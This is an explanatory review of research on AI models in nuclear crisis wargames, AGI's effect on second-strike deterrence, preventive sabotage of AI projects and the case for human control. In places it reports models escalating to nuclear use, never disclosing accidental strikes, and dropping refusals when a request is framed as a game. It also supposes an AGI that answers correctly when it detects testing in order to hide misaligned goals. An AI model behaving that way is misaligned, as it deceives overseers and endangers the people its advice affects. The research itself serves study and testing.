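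The scenarios make this less surprising. In most of them, the models were told that backing down would lead to disaster, such as allies defecting or rivals attacking everywhere. Territory also shifted toward whichever side escalated more. The game gave no points for avoiding nuclear war, so a model earned nothing by conceding to prevent one that would leave both sides worse off than losing.

The models' response to accidents is harder to explain by the scoring alone. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and the program prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, much as a government might after an unexplained launch. An opponent might not have believed a message saying that a strike was unintended, but sending one would have had very little downside.

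The models also behaved differently when they played themselves. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was nearly four points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy the other's cities, while the other made a milder nuclear threat. The copy that had been behind won. In another scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Each pair played only one game, which is too few to estimate what would happen if two rival states bought the same model.

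### 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more trials and a much simpler task. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, had two international relations experts write 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. Eight models each answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

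In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a named nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The program shuffled the options each time so that their order would not bias the results.

Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%.

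The models gave the same answer all five times to an escalation question in only 43% of cases, and in 24% of cases the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. A staff officer who asked once could therefore get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war that the model would not repeat if asked again. DeepSeek gave the least consistent advice, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions that it also answered without nuclear weapons. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

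The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on how the question was worded. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. In some questions, Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other models.

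Differences in a model's advice to different countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An American analyst using a model to predict North Korea's behavior would want it to take such differences into account. But the model might exaggerate them because so much of its training text about North Korea describes threats.

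Fixed options also influenced some of the results. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70% of the arms control questions. But when the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 14 times out of 24. In all 14 cases, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which is how arms control usually works.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to examine models before they inform real decisions. The company opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can show that two models differ but not which one gives better advice.

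### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question could change a model's decision. Nine models played the adviser to Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a made-up resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model made only one decision, in round ten.

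A nuclear launch guaranteed victory in every scenario. In the "desperate" scenario it was the only way to win, in the "balanced" scenario neither side was ahead, and in the "dominant" scenario Alpha would win without one. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of 30 runs in which the model launched.

| Model and scenario | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, balanced | 93% | 17% |
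| Claude Sonnet 4.6, dominant | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desperate | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, dominant | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, dominant | 100% | 97% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Launches were not always less frequent in languages other than English. In the dominant scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English but in every run in French and Portuguese.

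The language the model reasoned in seems to matter most. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt for the dominant scenario and told it to write all its analysis in Japanese. Claude launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to write in English. In Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of a strike and the millions of lives at stake, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons draws more on the experience of survivors, but could not inspect the models' training data to check.

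Claude launched in 40% of runs with the ordinary English prompt, but in 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write its analysis in English. The model, scenario and language were unchanged, yet that one sentence changed the launch rate more than switching the original prompt to Japanese did. This makes all the experiment's other numbers harder to interpret. If such a small change in wording can have this effect, a single launch rate is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a real staff officer's question.

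### Prompts that reduce escalation

Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to make a model escalate less in a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate more readily. They ran the 14-day game ten times for each change and scored every action from −2, for steps like peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

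Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Having the model write private notes about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57%. A more neutral instruction to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation had little effect.

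Nuclear actions were rare even in the original game, with about six across all eight countries and ten runs. There were none with the instruction to think about de-escalation. Countries given that instruction still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but less so than in the original game.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that a user who wants a less aggressive model can get one with little effort. They tested a single small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate might recommend de-escalation even when an enemy would take advantage of it. An official who wanted support for a strike could write a prompt that pushed the model toward escalation.

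Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps if its usual answer is sensible. If its usual answer is wrong, the user will get the wrong answer more often and be less likely to notice the problem by asking twice.

### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results can be compared.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
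|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options for a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a fictional state for up to 40 turns | 64% of appearances, counting accidents |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game where a launch always wins | 93% to 100% of runs, in every scenario and language |

Part of the gap comes from comparing rates per decision with rates per game. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them at least once in about 26% of 15-turn games. GPT-5.2 used them in 100% of its games with deadlines in Payne's study, so the rest of the difference must come mainly from the tasks. Touchent removed every practical reason not to launch, and Payne's games rewarded territory, whereas Jensen and colleagues did not tell the models what would count as winning.

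In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory discovered the importance of goals by accident. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. At first the players set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear war.

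Each version was run only a few times, so this is only a hypothesis. The players could also describe their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list, which may explain some of the difference from Payne's results. League and Dawson propose separating the effect of the goals from that of the move format by varying both while using one model and one scenario. They think a few hundred runs would be enough, which would make the experiment an inexpensive way to settle one of the main arguments in this field.

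*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and tend to discuss their doubts in private. This could explain why models treat concessions as dangerous, but it doesn't explain why changing a model's goal or adding one sentence would make so much difference. Both explanations could be partly right.

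Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people would. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but it is less of an objection to using them to study what a model might recommend to a president.

### Other reasons for caution

The models may not treat the scenarios as real. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that newer models that refused to find targets in drone and satellite images would comply when made to think it was a game. A high launch rate in a game might therefore disappear in a real crisis, but it might return if someone in the command center described the crisis as an exercise.

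Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the situation in the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A test based on the Cuban missile crisis could have the same problem, because a model's training data may include how the crisis ended.

Payne's tournament is too small to rank the models reliably, since each model appeared only 14 times. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances, which is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 84%. Claude used them in 86%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 96%. Claude never reached all-out war, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. These ranges are calculated as if the appearances were independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

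Most of the models are also already out of date. All three studies in the last table used GPT-5.2, but by November 2026 Vals AI was testing GPT-6 Astra. There is little evidence on how the newest models behave in a crisis. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a country could save 1,000 of its own civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A blogger's short test is weak evidence about either model, but the gap in Sonnet's results is too large to be chance, and the test suggests that even two current models from the same company can behave differently.

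The lack of a human comparison may be the biggest gap. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to people. Payne notes that the models used nuclear weapons far more often than states have in history, but so do people in wargames, as in the game about hacking nuclear command systems. The finding that models answered only 43% of escalation questions consistently is also hard to interpret, because nobody has asked a group of experts the same questions five times.

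### Testing a decision-support tool

A useful test of a tool that supports nuclear planners would have it summarize reports, list options and estimate how an adversary might react, because planners would use it for these tasks and rarely to play a head of state. For example, testers could give it 50 intelligence reports, three of which suggest that an apparent attack is an exercise, and check whether its one-page summary includes what those three say. They could mark the summary right or wrong on this point, which they could not do with an answer to whether Pakistan should threaten nuclear use.

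Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the whole system that people would use, including its instructions, documents and tools, because any of these can change its behavior. They also suggest repeating each question, shuffling the options and swapping the countries. Touchent's results are a reason to vary the language and wording too.

Rare failures take many repetitions to find. If a tool recommends a nuclear threat in 1% of runs, testers need to ask the same question 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition alone won't reveal a mistake that the tool makes every time, so testers also need to compare its answers with an outside standard, such as known facts or expert judgment.

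Some scenarios should call for a concession, some for a firm response, and some for waiting for more information. If the scoring always favored restraint, a tool could get a perfect score by recommending peace talks every time, even to a government whose opponent would use the delay to attack.

Tests also need human participants, because an AI tool matters only if it changes what people do. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which NATO defense attachés faced an AI-run Russian team. NSI designed it to test how well an off-the-shelf model could play an opponent, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions. Researchers could adapt this design by giving half of the human teams an AI adviser and comparing how often each group asked for more evidence, noticed a false report or chose to escalate.

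Because suppliers update their models, League and Dawson suggest storing a model locally for the length of a study, though this may rule out the newest commercial ones. They also want access to classified information and senior leaders, which few university researchers can get. The most useful results may therefore come from governments that plan to use the tools, and outsiders might never see those results.

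## What artificial general intelligence would change

All the evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in nuclear deterrence comes from argument and modelling. No state has said that AGI has a place in its deterrence posture, and there is no public evidence that any state has built AGI.

Specialists disagree even about when AGI will arrive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND does not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In the same publication, the political scientist James Fearon uses "AGI" for anything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have predicted that all of them would bring a military revolution.

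The strategic value of AGI depends heavily on whether it would let one state destroy or block another's second-strike force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can still answer pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If AGI took that option away, the state that had AGI could dominate its rivals. Otherwise, winning the AI race would be worth much less.

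### Destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others. On average, two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each one.

The table varies this example. The numbers are invented, each launcher carries one missile, and every launcher that survives and receives orders fires.

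| What the attacker can do | Chance that no missile lands | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy each launcher with 99% probability | 13% | 2 |
| Destroy each launcher with 99.9% probability | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99%, and defenses stop 90% of the missiles fired | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99%, with a 30% chance of first cutting off orders to all the launchers | 39% | 1.4 |
| 99%, with a 5% chance that a new decoy saves 100 launchers | 13% | 7 |

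A fairly good missile defense helps the attacker as much as a tenfold reduction in the number of launchers the attack misses. In the fourth row, all the launchers depend on one command network, so they no longer fail independently. A successful attack on the network would prevent all retaliation, so even a 30% chance of success triples the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation.

The attacker's mistakes can also be linked, as in the last row, where one unexpected decoy fools the software everywhere at once. The chance of complete success barely changes, but the average number of missiles that land more than triples.

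Submarines make the attacker's problem worse. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and fired them all, a defense that stopped 90% would still let 20 through.

Nobody could test such an attack in advance. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work the first time. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100%.

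### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Searching for submarines means covering tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy describes how AI might help by combining sonar with sensors that detect a steel hull's magnetism and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds satellite lasers, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine up to 200 meters down. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarine.

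Navies could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon repeats a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, states could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

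The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack, which is some evidence that a partial advantage doesn't lead to war, though AGI might offer a larger one.

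Mobile launchers would be easier to find in a surprise attack than after they had gone on alert. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so a surprise attacker would know where they were and would have to search only for a handful of submarines at sea. Once on alert, the launchers spread out and hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. A state that feared AGI could keep more of them on the road, but constant patrols would make accidents more likely and could look like preparations for war.

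### The cost of missile defense

Pimpale argues that an attack capable of disarming a nuclear power has been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the side building interceptors.

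AI may not cut costs that much. Pimpale uses the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that put 28% to 48% of their spending into research and development and another 21% or 22% into overheads such as finance and legal work. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31% to 51%, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the remaining costs too, because they include engineers' time and expensive parts. For example, a device that helps a satellite measure its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. But for total costs to fall tenfold, the remaining spending would have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%, and some of it pays for metal, welding and launch crews.

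A missile defense in orbit would also need an enormous number of interceptors, because most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale envisages about 100,000. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of success. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. If the requirement grew in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike, but not a full Russian attack.

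The time needed to build the systems for an attack would give the other side a chance to respond. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could attack. It might try to hide the work, for instance by disguising orbital weapons as data centers in space, but a spy could expose the plan.

The other side could use those years to build more missiles or find ways around the defense. Fearon lists hypersonic missiles, uncrewed submarines near ports, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's cities. Smuggling weapons is plausible, since Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could adapt to countermeasures faster than the defender could invent them. That is plausible for design work, but however quickly an AI designed a satellite, the attacker would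 still have to build and launch it.

### Drones and command networks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think he could be right but see two reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons can work with technology from the 1950s, which leaves little to hack, and physics limits how much useful information, such as a submarine's engine noise, travels through churning seawater.

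Production is another obstacle, because making one billion drones in three years would require making more than 900,000 a day. The drones would also have to reach hardened silos and hidden submarines without the first few thousand being detected.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, summarizes their view that even a 95% effective first strike would not give a state dominance. Instead of destroying the weapons, an attacker could try to stop the orders to fire them. According to Rodriguez, cyberattack may be the most plausible way to cut leaders off from their weapons, because the networks that connect deep bunkers to the forces are more exposed than the bunkers.

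Fearon would respond by isolating those networks more strictly from outside computers and using random codes on paper. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a few minutes or hours of confusion could give an attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons. If the target state has a dead hand like Perimeter, cutting off its leadership could help trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

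Fearon has the better argument when states have large, varied forces and time to adapt. He also cites Geist's claim that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be beyond any possible computer. That claim is less convincing, because an attacker might need only a good approximation. Uncertainty about whether the attack would work is a stronger obstacle.

The argument that AGI would defeat a second-strike force is stronger when the arsenal is small, and when AI advances too fast for the defender to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an American lead would probably not be enough to defeat the second-strike force of China, which has its own AI industry. It describes Russia as more vulnerable in the long run and the smaller nuclear powers as more vulnerable still. Fearon is more confident that even North Korea could deter an invasion if it arranged its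 forces properly.

Secure nuclear forces would not protect all of a country's interests. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI could more easily win wars against its rivals' allies, because the rivals would not risk their own destruction to defend those allies. In their example, the United States probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

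### AGI as planner and adviser

In a nuclear crisis, AGI could also change a state's own planning by continuously revising its prepared nuclear options as forces moved and intelligence arrived. A president might then get smaller options, better casualty estimates, and fewer targets taken from outdated maps.

If an AGI revised a plan every hour and a human team needed a day to review each version, the plan would have changed 24 times by the time the team finished. The team could limit its review to the important changes, but the AGI would be best placed to decide which ones those were.

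The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms may give commanders menus of options that neglect creative solutions. An AGI might be more inventive than a human staff, but a leader still couldn't see which options it had left out.

Checking advice becomes harder when the adviser is more capable than the people checking it. Suppose an AGI answers yes-or-no questions about an enemy correctly 95% of the time, the human staff do so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AGI is right about 83% of the time. A leader who only wanted to be right as often as possible would always follow the AGI, so the staff's review would never change the decision.

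Staff review of an AGI's judgment matters more when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a leader retaliates only if the AGI and the staff both report an attack. Both would do so in 1% of harmless cases, compared with 5% for the AGI alone, but both would detect only 76% of real attacks. Their agreement would also be weaker evidence if the staff got most of their information from the AGI.

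These figures also assume that the AGI is trying to give the right answer. The Modern War Institute essay points out that nuclear weapons never posed this problem. A Cold War doomsday device would have been a crude machine, whereas a superintelligent system might outwit its creators. Researchers use the term "alignment" for making an AI's goals and actions match what people intend.

A record of correct answers would be weaker evidence of an AGI's alignment than of its ability. An AGI with different goals from its users would answer 1,000 checkable questions as correctly as an aligned one if it detected that it was being tested. The difference might appear only in its answers to questions that nobody could check, such as whether an enemy would surrender after a limited strike.

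An AGI might give dangerous advice even without lying. Deterrence works on decision-makers who care about what retaliation would destroy. One commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI could restore itself from backups, and so might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. An adviser that reasoned this way would favor a first strike long before a president did.

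Enemy deception could add to the danger. The Modern War Institute essay warns that false sensor data might damage the features that keep an AGI aligned, and suggests that states might agree not to tamper with AI close to nuclear forces. This risk is speculative, since nobody has shown such a failure in a nuclear system.

### Bargaining and retaliation

Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

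In such a crisis, AGI could estimate how much the other side cares and find offers that both sides might accept. Sarah Kreps suggests that AGI could become a "cognitive infrastructure" that improves prediction and reduces misunderstandings. But neither side can easily prove how much it cares, and both have reason to exaggerate. Fearon also points out that if a general chose an attack route by flipping a coin in private, no AGI could predict the route before the order went out.

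Two AGIs might reach a settlement that exhausted officials had missed. Each might also advise its government that raising the risk a little further would be safe. If both were slightly overconfident, their advice could lead to a war that neither government wanted.

AGI might also try to persuade an enemy's leaders directly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that this would work well on an ordinary person but less well on someone with their own AI adviser. The essay also describes a strategy of making many small demands, each too minor to justify nuclear war. It is hard to know which demand would provoke a nuclear response, since that may depend on a leader's pride or domestic problems.

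Fear of a surprise attack could also lead governments to delegate retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give more people launch authority if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. Other states might build dead hand systems that launch unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If a state had to send the code every day, and each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 3.6%.

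An AGI could do better than a timer by checking whether an attack had really happened. But it might also decide not to launch, because retaliation may save nobody once the country has been destroyed. An enemy that expected this would have less to fear. The designers would have to choose between a weaker deterrent and a machine that would kill millions of people even when this would save nobody.

### Acting before AGI arrives

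States may react to AGI before anyone has built it. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. A government that expected a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful might launch a preventive attack to avoid a worse position later. The targets could include data centers, chip factories, power supplies or researchers.

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project faces arithmetic similar to that of a nuclear first strike. Suppose it expects a loss of 100 if the rival gains and uses a decisive advantage, and a loss of 30 from attacking now. If the attack is certain to work, attacking has the lower expected loss only when the probability that the rival would otherwise gain and use that advantage is above 30%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, this threshold rises to 60%.

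*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies three doubts that could keep a government below its threshold. The government may be unsure that AI can provide such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other states' survival. If Chinese leaders put the chances that these are true at 50%, 60% and 40%, the chance that all three are true would be 12%, well below both thresholds.

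Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the third chance through public promises, rules on how officials use powerful AI, or written instructions for AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. But breaking such a promise might seem much less damaging to the United States once AGI had made it far more powerful, and a future president might have different aims. They think credible restraint would be difficult if an American advantage were certain, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

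Their argument is also a partial reply to Pimpale, who thinks the leading country would have no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the country that is behind. The leader would benefit too if the treaty made a preventive attack less likely.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge preventive war unlikely. They think a state with AGI would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without it would be to attack to prevent one. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not give the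 United States supremacy.

Beliefs about AGI seem to affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the US government's response to a newly developed AGI. Participants who thought the first to have AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, bypassing those procedures could leave officials less time to check whether a rival's AI was as powerful as they feared.

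A government could instead make its arsenal harder to destroy. Doubling the 200 launchers in the earlier example to 400 would cut the chance of losing them all from 13% to about 2%. Pimpale expects worried states to expand their arsenals, but also to shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning, which would make false alarms more dangerous. Hiding weapons can also be dangerous. A state that secretly placed a nuclear device in an enemy's city might feel safer, but an enemy that discovered it would probably see it as preparation for an attack.

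Experts disagree about whether faster AI development would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence, so faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that faster development would make this worse. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which governments may be least willing to allow when they think they are close to winning.

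### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

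The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why states would have reason to interfere with a rival's effort to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeded, it could endanger other states by keeping control of the superintelligence, or everyone by losing control. The threat of a cyberattack might be enough to make the rival hold back. If it wasn't, other states could escalate to attacks on power plants or on the data centers themselves.

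Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because a nuclear explosion is obvious, while there is no clear point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. A state that acts too early could attack a harmless project, but if it waits, its rival could finish training the system first.

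Inspections would be difficult too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test exists for a dangerous AI model. Brundage suggests inspectors could instead account for how countries and companies use their advanced chips. That might reveal a very large secret project, but not the capabilities of a model built by a declared one.

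Sabotage itself is also hard to deter. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so a rival might try them even if they would probably fail. A hidden cyberattack or act of sabotage might also leave the victim unsure whom to punish.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. The results of any such model depend on the payoffs it assumes, and nobody knows how real leaders would weigh them. If both governments thought sabotage was worthwhile, they would carry it out rather than only threaten it. Each side might then face constant attacks on its AI projects, any of which could do more damage than intended.

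Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that states are tempted to sabotage such a rival whether or not anyone approves, and that the right safeguards could make this temptation less dangerous. They add that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a state could do to earn some of that trust.

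*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favor of mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, urging the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. This approach resembles protecting a second-strike force, because a state that expects to survive a setback has less reason to attack early. It would also make MAIM harder to enforce, since the threat of sabotage is weaker against a project that can withstand it.

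Sabotage of AI research could raise the risk of nuclear war if the same computers also served the armed forces. Suppose China disabled an American data center to delay a training run, without knowing that the center also processed missile warnings. American officers might suspect that a nuclear strike was coming, as they might after losing a satellite that has both conventional and nuclear roles. Keeping the two kinds of work on separate computers would reduce that risk, but only if the United States also told China which data centers supported its nuclear forces.

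## The arguments for keeping humans in the loop

Almost everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons wants a person to make the decision to launch, but their reasons differ, and not all of them call for the same kind of control. A person who is there to recognize false alarms needs good information and time to use it, while someone who is there only to answer for the decision might just need to sign the order.

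### Noticing what the machine missed

The most practical argument is that people can doubt a machine in a situation it wasn't built for, as Petrov did in 1983. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes machine learning as fundamentally statistical. A program learns which sensor readings go with missile launches without learning why. If a country tested a new kind of rocket, the program might classify it with high confidence as whatever it most resembled in the training data.

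Software can also do some of the checking for false alarms. Agahi describes how AI could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. A large nuclear attack would also be new to the people in the command center.

People can draw on information from outside the warning system. An officer can call a colleague at another base, or remember that the supposed attacker's president is on a state visit. The Cold War false alarms support this narrow argument for keeping humans in the loop, since people helped most when they had information that the warning system lacked.

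### Slowing a crisis down

Human involvement also slows decisions, and one panelist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) argued that delay can help calm a nuclear crisis. Diplomacy and other work done through people is slower and more constrained than an automated process. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, and officials later discarded them. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas suggested, so they need time to argue against them.

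A machine can also provide delay, though. Engineers could program a system to wait 20 minutes for more sensor data, and it would probably wait more reliably than a frightened president. A person who has 90 seconds to approve a recommendation adds almost no useful delay. Waiting is also risky for a state that could lose its missiles or leaders in the meantime.

The evidence therefore supports limits on speed at least as much as it supports human approval. Those limits would have to cover the plans behind a decision as well as the final order. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that a faster tempo could endanger human oversight of both.

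### Answering for the decision

Nobody can put software on trial or vote it out of office. Shanahan quotes General Cotton, who assured the Senate that AI will remain subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans".

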